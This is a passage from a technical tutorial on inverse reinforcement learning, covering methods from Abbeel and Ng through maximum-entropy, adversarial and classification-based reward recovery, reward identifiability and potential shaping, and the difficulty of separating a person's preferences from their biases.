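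Abbeel and Ng prove that the search ends after a limited number of rounds, and that m = 2k/(ε(1−γ))² × log(2k/δ) demonstrations are enough to succeed with probability 1 − δ, where k is the number of features. For 15 features, an error of 5% of the largest possible return and a 95% chance of success, the formula gives about 77,000. In practice they needed far fewer. In a driving simulator they built with 15 features for the lane and the nearest car, one of them drove in each of five styles for two minutes.

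In the "nice" style, the driver avoided all collisions. The learned policy was in collision 0.01% of the time, and the inferred reward gave collisions a weight of −0.08. In the "nasty" style, the driver tried to hit other cars and was in collision 11.7% of the time. The learned policy was in collision 13.3% of the time, and the weight was +0.23. The method copies whatever goal the demonstrator has, so the designer needs to choose demonstrators carefully.

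The learned weights are less reliable than the driving they produce. In a third style, the driver stayed in the middle lane and ignored the other cars. The weight on collisions was correctly close to zero, but the left lane got −0.28 and the right lane −0.51, although the driver had never entered either. Abbeel and Ng say that the algorithm need not recover the true reward and that their guarantee covers only performance. They also chose each final policy by inspection and had no true reward to score it against.

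### Treating each choice as evidence

Both methods so far look for a reward under which the expert does better than every alternative. Real demonstrators sometimes choose badly and care about things that no feature records, so there may be no reward under which they clearly do better. The methods also don't measure how uncertain the inferred reward is.

In 2007, Ramachandran and Amir treated the problem as one of Bayesian inference. The designer starts with a prior, which is a probability for each possible reward function, and updates it on the demonstrations D:

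P(R | D) ∝ P(D | R) × P(R).

To calculate P(D | R), the designer needs a model of the demonstrator that allows for mistakes. Bayesian IRL assumes the demonstrator is Boltzmann-rational, taking action a in state s with probability proportional to exp(αQ(s, a)), where Q(s, a) is the return from taking a and acting optimally afterwards. The larger α is, the more reliably the demonstrator picks the best action.

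Zero reward satisfies Ng and Russell's inequalities whatever the demonstrator does, but under this model it predicts random behaviour, so repeated choices of the same option count against it. Suppose the robot's designer considers two hypotheses equally likely: that going to the hall is worth 1 more than staying in the kitchen, and that neither is worth anything. With α = 1, the demonstrator picks the hall 73% of the time under the first hypothesis and 50% under the second. After three choices of the hall in a row, the probability of the first hypothesis is 76%, and after ten it is 98%.

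The result is a distribution over rewards, from which the designer can see where the data are sparse. To explore it, the program proposes a small change to the reward, checks how well the new reward explains the data and accepts or rejects the change accordingly. Each check requires solving the MDP again to get new values of Q.

Ng and Russell's older algorithm also implicitly assumes a prior. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, report Ramachandran and Amir's finding that the algorithm returns the most probable reward under a prior favouring rewards that are zero in most states. That prior suits a task with a few goals, but perhaps not driving, where nearly every moment involves some trade-off.

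Bayesian IRL has a fault that Rawat and Rust call label bias. Among equally good routes, it assigns a higher probability to those with fewer junctions. Suppose a driver can take a direct road or a road that forks into two, and all three routes are equally good. The model splits the probability equally at each choice, so the direct road gets 50% and the other two routes get 25% each.

### Maximum entropy

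Maximum-entropy IRL, which Brian Ziebart and colleagues introduced in 2008, assigns probabilities to whole trajectories. It keeps Abbeel and Ng's condition that the model's expected features must match the demonstrator's. Many distributions over trajectories meet that condition, and the method picks the one with the highest entropy, which is the one that spreads the probability most evenly. Any other choice would build in a preference that the data don't support. The solution has the form

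P(τ) = exp(w·f(τ)) / Z,

where f(τ) is the vector of total features along trajectory τ, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Equally good routes are now equally likely, so the three roads in the last example get a third each.

The weights that satisfy the matching condition are also those that make the demonstrations most probable. To find them, a program repeatedly moves the weights in the direction of the gradient, which is

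demonstrated features − features the model expects.

If the demonstrators pay fewer tolls than the model predicts, the weight on tolls goes down. When the reward is a weighted sum of features, the objective has only one maximum, so fitting can start from any weights and still reach it.

Suppose three routes connect two towns. The main road takes 30 minutes, the toll road takes 20 minutes and has one toll, and the back road takes 40 minutes. If time is measured in tens of minutes, the routes' features are (3, 0), (2, 1) and (4, 0). Drivers choose these routes 30%, 60% and 10% of the time, so the average trip takes 0.3 × 3 + 0.6 × 2 + 0.1 × 4 = 2.5 units of time and involves 0.6 tolls.

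With both weights at zero, the model assigns the routes equal probability, so the expected time is 3 units and the expected number of tolls is 0.33. The gradient is (2.5 − 3, 0.6 − 0.33), or (−0.5, +0.27). A step of size 1 makes these the new weights.

| Route | Drivers | Model with zero weights | After one step | At the solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main road | 30% | 33% | 27% | 30% |
| Toll road | 60% | 33% | 57% | 60% |
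| Back road | 10% | 33% | 16% | 10% |

The first step makes tolls look attractive because more drivers take the toll road than the model predicted, and the model does not yet account for how much drivers dislike time on the road. After the second step, the model predicts that 61% of drivers will take the toll road, which is too many, so the weight on tolls starts to fall.

In this small case we can find the final weights directly. The main road and the back road differ only by ten minutes, and drivers choose the main road three times as often, so ten extra minutes must lower the reward by log 3, or 1.10. Drivers choose the toll road twice as often as the main road, so its reward must be higher by log 2, or 0.69. It saves ten minutes, which adds 1.10, so the toll must lower the reward by the difference, 0.41. The weights are therefore about −1.10 for every ten minutes and −0.41 for a toll.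 A toll lowers the reward as much as 0.41/1.10 of ten minutes, or 3.7 minutes.

The perfect fit is little evidence that time and tolls are the right features, because two weights can fit almost any two independent percentages. If drivers avoided the back road because it was steep, the method would count their dislike of hills as a dislike of delay. With thirty routes and the same two features, a mistake like this would probably produce a poor fit.

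Ziebart and colleagues applied the method to taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, and it correctly predicted nearly 80% of the paths held out for testing. The 2008 version needed a correction for settings where actions have random outcomes. It counted the randomness of the environment as well as that of the driver's choices towards entropy, which made gambles look attractive, such as taking a road that is sometimes clear and sometimes jammed. The same group's 2010 version, maximum causal entropy, counts only the randomness in the choices.

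### Why fitting is slow

A program can list three routes, but the number of routes through a city grows exponentially with the number of junctions. Maximum-entropy IRL therefore calculates the probabilities one state at a time, from two equations:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′), summed over next states s′

V(s) = log Σ exp(Q(s, a)), summed over actions a.

The second equation is a soft maximum. It is close to the largest Q if one action is far better than the rest, and higher if several are good. A fork with two equally good roads gets a bonus of log 2, which makes each of those roads as likely as the direct one. The probability of an action is exp(Q(s, a) − V(s)).

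The program applies these equations repeatedly until the values converge, then follows the resulting policy forward to compute its expected features before taking one gradient step. That step changes the reward, so the program must recompute every value. This inner loop of IRL amounts to solving a complete reinforcement learning problem for each small change in the weights.

According to Rawat and Rust, the work for one sweep through the states grows with the number of actions times the square of the number of states. If six quantities describe a robot's state and a designer divides each into ten levels, there are a million states. With five actions, a sweep takes about 5 trillion operations. With a discount factor of 0.99, it may take nearly 700 sweeps to reduce the error a thousandfold, and fitting may need hundreds of gradient steps. Road maps require much less computation because each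 junction leads to only a few others and the program can skip the rest. The method also requires the designer to know the transition probabilities, which is reasonable for a map but not for a robot handling cloth.

Chelsea Finn and colleagues reduced this computation in 2016 with guided cost learning. They replaced the list of features with a neural network and no longer solved the inner problem to completion after each change in the reward. Instead, their program improves the policy a little, runs the policy to get sample trajectories and reweights them to match the current reward. For example, if the policy takes a trajectory 10% of the time and the current reward implies 30%, that trajectory counts three times. This made it possible to learn rewards for continuous movements.

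### Adversarial methods

Adversarial methods go further and need only samples of behaviour, with no transition probabilities. They train two networks against each other. In generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which Jonathan Ho and Stefano Ermon proposed in 2016, a discriminator D looks at a state and action and estimates the probability that they came from the expert and not the agent. The agent is trained by reinforcement learning to fool it. Rawat and Rust give the objective as

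min over π, max over D: E_expert[log D(s, a)] + E_π[log(1 − D(s, a))] − λH(π),

where H(π) is the entropy of the agent's policy and λ sets how much it counts.

GAIL produces a policy but not a reward that a designer could use elsewhere. The best possible discriminator, D, compares how often the expert and the agent visit each state and action. Once the agent matches the expert perfectly, D is 1/2 everywhere the expert goes, so a reward of log D is the same for all those states and actions. Before that point, the reward depends on these visit frequencies, which reflect the environment as well as the expert's preferences.

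Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), from Justin Fu and colleagues in 2018, builds the discriminator so that a reward can be taken out of it. The discriminator is

D = exp(f) / (exp(f) + π(a | s)), with f = g(s, a) + γh(s′) − h(s).

After training, the designer keeps g as the reward and discards h. To see why this can work, suppose the agent matches the expert, so that D is 1/2. Then exp(f) equals π(a | s), so f is the logarithm of the expert's action probability. In the maximum-entropy model, this logarithm is Q(s, a) − V(s). If each action in a given state has only one possible outcome and the reward r depends only on the state, this logarithm equals r(s) + γV(s′) − V(s). f has the same form, with g in place of the reward and h in place of the value. Fu and colleagues prove that under these conditions, and with g restricted to depend only on the state, g is the true reward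 plus a constant.

They tested the difference on a simulated four-legged ant by disabling two of its legs after training. The ant trained with GAIL failed completely. A new agent trained with the reward from AIRL learned to crawl.

These conditions matter because if the reward depends on the action, as when a driver pays a toll, a change in h can offset a change in g, and g may no longer be the true reward. Rawat and Rust describe one solution, from a 2026 study by Peter Lee, K. Sudhir and Tong Wang of people reading serialised fiction. A reader can always stop, so the researchers set both the reward for stopping and the value afterwards to zero. This gave them a fixed scale for measuring the reward for reading another chapter.

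### The same model in economics

Economists have inferred rewards from sequences of choices since the 1980s, under the name dynamic discrete choice. John Rust's 1987 model of when to replace an engine is a classic example. Economists and IRL researchers explain choices that look imperfect differently. An economist assumes that the driver who takes the back road has a private reason, such as visiting a friend on the way, and is making the best choice given that reason. The observer sees only the time and the toll, so the choice looks random. In maximum-entropy IRL, the driver does choose at random, as if the reward included a bonus for randomness.

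Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that these are the same model if the private reasons follow a Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve) with a mean of zero and a standard scale, and if entropy has a weight of 1. Both assumptions then lead to the same values, action probabilities and distribution of trajectories, so no one could use a record of behaviour to distinguish them.

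The difference still matters for what the designer does next. An agent that maximises the reward learned from the three routes will take the toll road every time. This is reasonable if the drivers who went another way were careless. But if 40% of drivers had good private reasons to go another way, the agent has learned what suits most drivers and would be a poor guide for the rest.

Economists also encountered the inner loop before IRL researchers did. Rust's original method, the nested fixed point algorithm, solves the planning problem again for each trial value of the weights, as maximum-entropy IRL does. In 1993, Joseph Hotz and Robert Miller found a way to avoid this. The demonstrators have already solved the planning problem, so the frequencies of their choices contain the solution. A researcher can estimate these frequencies and use them to work out the values by solving one set of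 linear equations for each feature and one more for the private reasons. The researcher then fits the weights without solving the planning problem again. This is faster but less precise, because errors in the estimated frequencies carry over into the reward.

Rawat and Rust list several recent methods that build on this. Some learn the values directly from recorded transitions, so they don't need the transition probabilities. A 2026 method by Oğuz and Bray avoids the inner loop by rewriting the equations, and they report that it runs up to a thousand times faster.

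### Reward recovery as classification and regression

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) reduces the whole task to two kinds of routine machine learning. Its method, GenPQR, works like this:

1. Train a classifier to predict the demonstrator's action from the state. This is behaviour cloning, and it gives an estimate of π(a | s).
2. Choose a reference point for the reward in each state. The designer might know that doing nothing has a reward of 0, for example. More generally, the designer picks a reference policy μ and fixes its average reward in each state at g(s).
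3. Use regression to find the function Q that satisfies Q(s, a) = log π(a | s) − g(s) + γE[Q(s′, a′)], where a′ is an action chosen by μ in the next state.
4. Calculate the reward as r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Q̄(s) + g(s), where Q̄(s) is the average of Q over the actions that μ would choose.

The third step evaluates a fixed policy, so it doesn't search for the best action. The program fits Q to the right-hand side of the equation, recalculates the right-hand side with the new Q, and repeats this a few times. This whole procedure runs only once, whereas the inner loop runs again every time the weights change.

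Choosing among the three routes is a single decision with no next state, so no regression is needed. If the main road is the reference and has a reward of 0, the toll road gets log(0.6/0.3) = 0.69 and the back road gets log(0.1/0.3) = −1.10. These are the same differences as before, obtained without any gradient steps. The method gives a reward for each route, but a designer who wanted to know how much a toll lowers the reward would still have to relate these rewards to time and tolls.

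In experiments, GenPQR recovered rewards more accurately than DeepPQR, an earlier method that needs one reference action with a known reward. It was also more stable when demonstrators rarely took that action or had many actions to choose from. Something other than an action could also serve as the reference, such as the average outcome of standard care in historical medical records.

The simplification has drawbacks. The theory requires the demonstrator to take every action with some probability in every state, and the logarithm of a very small probability is hard to estimate. If experts almost never drive off the road, the classifier has little data to distinguish a probability of one in a thousand from one in a million, yet their logarithms differ by 6.9, on a scale where ten minutes lowers the reward by 1.1. A wrong reference point also gives a wrong reward, even if the predicted behaviour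 is perfect.

### When copying is enough

GenPQR starts by learning a policy π that copies the demonstrator's behaviour. The paper shows that a designer can stop there if the environment and the discount factor stay the same. In that case, log π(a | s) can serve as the reward, and any two policies will differ in value by exactly as much as they would under the true reward. A company comparing two ways of routing cars over the same roads therefore needs only a model of what drivers do.

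Copying behaviour stops working when circumstances change. If the government abolishes the toll in the three-route example, a copy of the old behaviour still sends 60% of drivers along that road. The learned weights predict 69%, because only the road's 20 minutes now count against it. Economists infer rewards mainly to predict responses to such changes. Rawat and Rust describe a study of car taxes in Denmark. These taxes had been among the highest in the world for so long that there was little past variation to learn from, so the researchers estimated what buyers wanted and then simulated how they would respond to other taxes. Two other studies provide some evidence that such predictions are reliable. In each, a model fitted only to the control group of a field experiment accurately predicted how the treated group would change its behaviour.

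A reward may also be worth inferring if demonstrations are scarce and the goal is simple. Abbeel and Ng tested this on a grid of 128 by 128 squares, divided into 64 regions, only a few of which carried a reward. Their method nearly matched the expert after a handful of demonstrations. An agent that copied the expert's action in familiar squares and moved at random elsewhere needed far more demonstrations. But the test suited IRL well, because the expert was optimal, the true reward had exactly the form the method assumed, and the agent could work out the best policy for any reward it was given. Copying looks better if many demonstrations cover the situations the agent will meet, or if no one can write down suitable features.

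Imitation can also be combined with reinforcement learning. In a 2023 study of self-driving cars, Yiren Lu and colleagues found that the combination led to 38% fewer safety failures than imitation alone.

An inferred reward adapts to new settings better than copied behavior only if it separates the demonstrator's goals from the effects of the environment. Rawat and Rust warn that a car trained on a reward learned in a city may drive well there but fail on country roads, where traffic behaves differently. If city drivers keep to 30 miles an hour, they may value low speed, or they may be stuck behind other cars. A reward based on the wrong explanation will fit the city recordings just as well as one based on the right explanation.

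## What demonstrations leave undetermined

The uncertainty about why city drivers keep to 30 miles an hour is an example of a general problem. Even with unlimited demonstrations, known transition probabilities and a correct model of how the demonstrator chooses, many reward functions explain the behaviour equally well. The reward is therefore not identifiable from behaviour in one environment.

A demonstrator's policy contains too few numbers to determine the reward. With 100 states and four actions, a reward for each state and action consists of 400 numbers. The policy gives four probabilities in each state, but these add up to 1, so only three per state are independent, or 300 in total. That leaves 100 numbers undetermined, one for each state.

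Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, describe this freedom exactly for a maximum-entropy demonstrator. Choose any number v(s) for each state, and the reward

r(s, a) = log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′), summed over next states s′

produces the observed policy π, with v as its value function. The demonstrations show how attractive each action is compared with the others. They don't show how much of that attraction is immediate reward and how much is the value of the place the action leads to.

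### Potential shaping

Any two of these rewards differ by a change called potential shaping, which Andrew Ng and colleagues introduced in 1999. Assign each state a number Φ(s), its potential, with 0 for states where the task ends. Then add the discounted potential of the next state to the reward for each step, and subtract the potential of the current state:

r′(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

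The agent gains a state's potential on arriving and loses it on leaving. Over a whole trajectory, these gains and losses cancel except for −Φ(s₀), where Φ(s₀) is the potential of the starting state. The policy doesn't affect the starting state, so adding these terms to the reward doesn't change which policy is best.

Suppose a task without discounting starts in state A. Action L gives a reward of 1 and leads to X, while action R gives 0 and leads to Y. Leaving X or Y gives 0 and ends the task. If shaping assigns Y a potential of 5 and every other state 0, the reward for R becomes 5 and the reward for leaving Y becomes −5, so the total reward is still 1 for L and 0 for R. A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator with α = 1 would choose L 73% of the time under either reward function, so noise in the choices doesn't help distinguish the two.

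Suppose the environment changes so that R now leads to X. The agent still gets a reward of 5 for R, but it no longer passes through Y, where it would have lost that 5.

| Path from A | True reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| L to X | 1 + 0 = 1 | 1 + 0 = 1 |
| R to Y (training) | 0 + 0 = 0 | 5 − 5 = 0 |
| R to X (after the change) | 0 + 0 = 0 | 5 + 0 = 5 |

The shaped reward is now higher for R than for L, by 5 to 1, but the true reward is still higher for L. The error, which made no difference in training, has therefore reversed the decision.

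The example depends on the program storing one reward for each state and action. If it also stored a separate reward for each next state, it could apply the shaping formula to the new step from A to X, which would give R a reward of 0. As Cao and colleagues note, shaping in that form is harmless in every MDP. But no demonstration contains a step where R leads to X, so the data would not determine the correct reward for that step.

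Rewards that depend on the next state also introduce a new ambiguity. Suppose that R leads to X or Y with equal probability. A reward of 10 for landing in X and −10 for landing in Y averages 0, the same as the true reward. If the odds shift to 60:40, R is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2, which is more than the reward for L. With rewards of 1,000 and −1,000, it would be worth 200. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) prove a general version of this in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. If the transition probabilities for a state and action change, then for any number, some reward fits the training data perfectly and averages that number for that state and action in the new environment.

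### What different data can recover

Skalse and colleagues also work out what unlimited data of several kinds would leave undetermined about the reward. None of these kinds would determine the reward for steps that can't occur.

| Source of data | What remains open |
|---|---|
| A demonstrator who always acts optimally | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal, including how much better they are |
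| A Boltzmann-rational or maximum-entropy demonstrator | Potential shaping, and how an action's reward divides among its possible outcomes |
| Noisy comparisons of whole trajectories | Potential shaping with the same potential in every starting state |
| Noisy comparisons of trajectory fragments | Nothing else |

A demonstrator who makes mistakes reveals more about how strongly they prefer an option than a perfect one does. If a demonstrator always chooses option L, the designer can't tell whether they prefer it by 0.01 or by 100. But if they choose it 73% of the time, and the designer knows how noisy their choices are, the designer can infer that they prefer it by 1.

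Comparisons of fragments remove the ambiguity because they separate a step from what follows. A person comparing the single steps L and R would choose L 73% of the time under the true reward and R 98% of the time under the shaped one. This result requires exact choice probabilities and noise of exactly the assumed form. It also requires people to judge a step without thinking about where it leads, which may be hard. Someone who considers the consequences is comparing whole trajectories, and the two rewards agree on those.

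As with copying, the ambiguity left by a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator is harmless while the environment stays the same, but it becomes a problem when the agent has to act in a different one.

### A second environment, or a deadline

Demonstrations from a second environment can resolve much of the ambiguity left by the first. After R has been redirected to X, a demonstrator following the true reward would choose R 27% of the time, while one following the shaped reward would choose it 98% of the time. A handful of choices would be enough to tell which reward the demonstrator is following.

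A second demonstrator with the same reward but less patience would also help. If this person values the next step's reward at half its size, the shaped reward makes R worth 5 − 2.5 = 2.5. It then predicts that they will choose R 82% of the time, whereas the true reward still predicts 27%.

Cao and colleagues prove a general version. They consider two maximum-entropy demonstrators who are assumed to share a reward but have different discount factors or transition probabilities, all of which the designer knows. If the two settings differ enough, at most one reward, up to a constant, explains both policies. The settings differ enough when a certain set of linear equations has only trivial solutions, which the designer can check before collecting any data.

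Passing the check may not be enough in practice. Suppose R leads to X only 1% of the time in the second environment and otherwise to Y, as before. Under the true reward, the demonstrator would choose L 73.1% of the time, compared with 72.1% under the shaped reward. That gap would reach two standard errors only after about 8,000 observed choices. Cao and colleagues recommend looking at the condition number of the equations, which measures how much they magnify small errors in the estimated policies.

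A deadline can make a reward identifiable without a second environment. *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Shiragur and colleagues, 2021) studies maximum-entropy demonstrators with a fixed number of steps, a reward that stays the same throughout, and actions whose outcomes are certain. The demonstrator's last choice reflects only immediate reward because no steps follow it. Earlier choices also reflect what comes later, so comparing them with the last choice separates immediate reward from later effects. The reward is then identifiable up to a constant if the demonstrator has enough time and can move around freely enough. Cao and colleagues extend the result to actions with random outcomes.

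"Freely enough" excludes some ordinary environments. For example, a robot on a chessboard might have to move one square up, down, left or right at every step, so that it alternates between black and white. Adding c to the reward on white squares and subtracting c/γ on black ones does not change its behaviour, because each gain is cancelled by the discounted loss on the next step. Allowing the robot to stay where it is removes this ambiguity.

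### Assumptions that narrow the choice

Designers often have only one environment and no deadline, and so have to assume something about the reward.

Researchers often assume, as in AIRL, that the reward depends only on the state. For environments where each action in a given state has only one possible outcome, Cao and colleagues show that such a reward is identifiable up to a constant if and only if all the states are linked. Two states are linked if different actions can lead to them from the same state, or if a chain of such pairs connects them. On the chessboard, squares of the same colour are linked, but black and white squares are linked only if the robot can stay put. Fu and colleagues had stated a similar condition for AIRL, but Cao and colleagues found its wording imprecise and, on some readings, too weak.

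The state-only assumption gives the wrong answer in the A, X, Y example, where the true reward is for taking L. A state-only reward can fit the same choices only by making X worth 1 more than Y. When both actions lead to X, that reward predicts indifference, but the demonstrator still prefers L. In larger problems the data can expose this mistake, because a state-only reward has to satisfy many more equations than it has unknowns, but in this example it has to satisfy only one equation, and it does.

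Knowing the reward of one reference action in each state fixes the free number for that state. Kang traces this approach in economics to a 2002 work by Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar. If the designer knows that leaving Y has a reward of 0, the potential of 5 is impossible. But a designer who wrongly believes that leaving Y has a reward of -5 will recover exactly the shaped reward.

Using several environments or demonstrators requires assuming that the reward is the same across all of them. This assumption is partly testable, since people with different goals will often produce policies that no single reward can explain. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* assumes that demonstrators are optimal rather than noisy. With suitably chosen environments, it recovers a state-only reward up to a constant and a scale. The scale remains unknown because optimal choices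 don't show how strong a preference is.

Sparsity priors favour the simplest reward that fits. In the example, the true reward has one nonzero value and the shaped reward has three, so a preference for zeros would pick the true one. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, apply this idea to rewards that change over time, where each moment adds its own ambiguity. Their algorithm works backwards from the end of the task, extending each interval for as long as one constant reward can explain the behaviour and starting a new interval when none can. They prove that it finds the smallest possible number of reward changes in polynomial time. A second method looks for a reward built from as few features as possible, using an approximation that standard software can solve. In several grid worlds, the recovered rewards were easier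 to interpret and transferred better than those from existing methods. These priors suit preferences that are simple or steady, but would make gradually shifting goals look like occasional abrupt changes.

### Averaging over the rewards that remain

A designer who can't justify any of these assumptions still has to choose a policy. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) compares three ways to choose one. Most methods pick one compatible reward arbitrarily, with no assurance that it is right. Others minimise the largest possible loss over all compatible rewards, which can be overcautious and hard to compute. Lazzati and Metelli prefer to minimise the average loss over those rewards.

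A policy's return is a weighted sum of the rewards, so its average return over many reward functions equals its return under the average of those functions. The designer can therefore compute this average, or centroid, and plan with it alone.

The result depends on which rewards go into the average. In the A, X, Y example, if the potential at Y is equally likely to be anything from −5 to 5, its average is 0 and the agent correctly chooses L after the change. If the range is 0 to 10, the average is 5 and the agent chooses R. Some limit is necessary because the set of compatible rewards is unbounded.

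Lazzati and Metelli show that giving equal weight to every reward between −1 and 1 favours some policies before anyone has demonstrated anything. For example, suppose an agent must choose between two doors, one leading to a room with one action and the other to a room with two. If only those three actions carry rewards, and each reward is equally likely to be anything from −1 to 1, the second door is the better choice two-thirds of the time, because the agent can take the better of two draws. They construct sets of rewards that remove this bias, and derive formulas for the centroid under optimal, Boltzmann-rational and maximum-entropy demonstrators.

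They also prove that an algorithm can efficiently estimate the centroid from recorded demonstrations, and they use simulations to illustrate how the resulting behaviour relates to the expert's. But a policy that does well on average can still do badly under the demonstrator's actual reward. PG-BROIL, developed by Javed, Brown and colleagues (2021), trains a policy to hedge against uncertainty about the reward and works in continuous environments. They report that it outperformed existing imitation methods.

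### Carrying a reward to new dynamics

Even after a designer chooses one reward, estimation errors can grow when that reward is transferred to a new environment. In *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026) consider demonstrations from one setting, such as a test track, and an agent that must act in another, such as city streets. They use a reference policy to select a single reward, as GenPQR does.

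Hao and colleagues solve the equations for the track and the city together. The more obvious procedure is to estimate the reward from the track and then plan for the city as if that estimate were exact, which carries any error in the estimate into the plan. Solving the equations together cancels the direct effect of small errors in the fit to the track, leaving only terms that shrink much faster as the fit improves. Errors in estimating how each environment behaves remain under both procedures.

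They prove bounds on the error in the estimated values and on how much return the resulting policy loses. A test in a sepsis treatment simulator agreed with the theory. The joint method needs data on transitions in the new environment and demonstrations that cover the situations a good policy would meet there. With unlimited data, the two procedures give the same answer, so if the reference reward is wrong, both will converge on the same wrong policy. Solving the equations jointly therefore reduces statistical error but does not resolve the ambiguity.

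Even a known reward may not be enough to predict what another agent will do. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025), an AI system chooses between two treatments for a disease that also depends on blood pressure. An observer sees its decisions and their results, including the utility it is trying to maximise. Two models of the disease fit everything the observer has seen, but they imply different best treatments once patients start taking another drug that holds their blood pressure at one value. On a scale from −1 to 1, the advantage of one treatment over the other could then be anywhere from −0.4 to 0.8. Such bounds tend to be more useful if the new condition was already common in the data, and sometimes they rule out a decision.

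### Checking a fitted reward

A practitioner can look for the problem by fitting the reward several times from different random starting points. If the fits explain the demonstrations equally well, the practitioner can plan with each one, first in the training environment and then in altered versions where, for example, a road is closed or an action leads to a different state. If the resulting policies agree in the training environment but differ in an altered one, the demonstrations don't determine what the agent should do there. Comparing policies is more useful than comparing rewards, because shaping can make equivalent rewards look very different.

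Agreement between fits proves less, because the fits may all share a bias. For instance, many programs penalise large rewards. In the A, X, Y example, a penalty on the squares of the rewards makes every run assign 0.25 to L and to leaving X, and −0.25 to R and to leaving Y. When R is redirected, L leads by 0.5 instead of 1. The agent still makes the right choice, but repeated fitting would not have revealed that half the preference was missing.

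The designer can more safely create the alternatives deliberately, by adding shaping terms, calculated with the training dynamics, for many different potentials and planning again in the new environment with each. In the example, any potential above 1 at Y reverses the decision. If no plausible potential changes the plan, this ambiguity doesn't matter for that change of environment. If some do, the designer knows which situation to ask about, and can watch the demonstrator there or ask someone to compare the steps in question.

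New demonstrations of this kind test the whole model, including its assumptions about how the demonstrator chooses. If the model's predictions fail, the reward may be wrong, or the demonstrator may make mistakes the model doesn't allow for.

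## Allowing for demonstrators who make mistakes

The usual IRL models of the demonstrator allow for random slips at most. People also repeat the same mistakes, and if the model leaves out such a mistake, the fitted reward will represent it as a preference.

Suppose someone can have a snack now or a restaurant meal next week. She values the snack at 10 and the meal at 15, but she is present-biased, and when she chooses, she divides the value of anything t weeks away by 1 + t. The meal counts for only 7.5, so she takes the snack. If we assume she is patient, we infer from this choice that she values the meal less than the snack. An agent trained on the inferred reward would bring her the snack even if she could have the meal immediately.

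Allowing for random mistakes doesn't solve this. Suppose a Boltzmann-rational model assumes that she picks an option worth 5 more than the alternative 73% of the time. If the meal is worth 15 and the snack 10, she has a 27% chance of choosing the snack once, but only about a 2 in a million chance of choosing it ten times in a row. The model treats each mistake as independent, so every time she repeats it, the evidence that she prefers the snack gets stronger.

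More varied choices would expose the problem. Offered the snack in 52 weeks or the meal in 53, she compares 10/53 = 0.19 with 15/54 = 0.28 and picks the meal. No patient person with fixed values would consistently take the snack now but the meal next year. But a perfectly rational person who gets 6 extra points from having something straight away would make the same choices (16 against 15 now, and 15 against 10 next year). A good assistant would help her wait for the meal if she is present-biased, but give her the snack if she enjoys having something straight away.

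### Why behaviour can't separate goals from mistakes

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a general version of this. They describe a person by a reward function and a planner, which is a rule that takes any reward function and returns a policy. The planner contains all the person's rationality and all their biases. An observer who knows exactly what the person would do in every situation still can't tell which pair produced the behaviour. At least three very different pairs always fit:

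| Planner | Reward function |
|---|---|
| Rational: takes the action with the highest reward | R: 1 for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else |
| Anti-rational: takes the action with the lowest reward | −R |
| Indifferent: does what the person does, whatever the reward | 0 for everything |

Every reward function fits the behaviour if the observer pairs it with a suitable planner. Demonstrations in a second environment can resolve the ambiguity from potential shaping, but they don't help here, because each pair of planner and reward function already accounts for what the person does in every environment.

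Scientists often choose between theories that fit equally well by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward, and show that this doesn't pick out the right pair:

1. Any pair that explains the behaviour can be used to compute it, so the pair can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour itself.
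2. A few extra lines turn that program into any of the pairs in the table. For R, for example, the lines are "return 1 if this is what the person would do, and 0 otherwise".
3. The three pairs are therefore about as simple as any explanation can be.

Simplicity also can't distinguish a sensible account of someone from its exact opposite, because reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward adds only a few symbols to the description.

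Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that a sensible account is longer than the three in the table, because it has to specify each bias in detail. For example, seeing an irrelevant number changes what people will pay for goods, and the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Their conclusion doesn't depend on this conjecture, since a sensible account that was equally short would only tie with the others. Counting the program's running time as well as its length doesn't help either. A programmer could invent a language in which the sensible account was a single symbol, but would have to know that account first.

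The essay *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* points out that this kind of tie is harmless in physics, where two theories that make identical predictions are equally useful for making them. But an agent that maximises R does the opposite of one that maximises −R.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, reaches a similar conclusion in his essay *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*. He imagines a designer with unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The designer's task is to find any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. The table is enough to imitate the person perfectly, but to do better, the designer must decide which parts of the behaviour are mistakes. Predictive accuracy can't guide that decision, because a model that treats the mistakes as goals can predict just as well. More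 data and faster computers would therefore not resolve the main difficulty. The argument matters much less for agents that only need to copy their demonstrators.

### Adding what behaviour leaves out

People judge each other's goals and mistakes all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share some assumptions, called normative assumptions, that did not come from observation alone. Even a weak normative assumption can rule out many explanations of behaviour. A designer who assumes that people choose better than chance when a decision is easy can rule out the anti-rational planner. If the designer assumes that people choose more wisely in advance than when tempted, it follows that the person in the snack example prefers the meal.

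Psychologists studying known biases can measure how steeply people discount a reward delayed by a week, and a designer can build that curve into the planner. But calling the curve a bias rather than a preference is a normative assumption, and people disagree about such cases. When psychologists asked people about the Allais paradox, a famous puzzle of rational choice, participants disagreed about which answer was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument.

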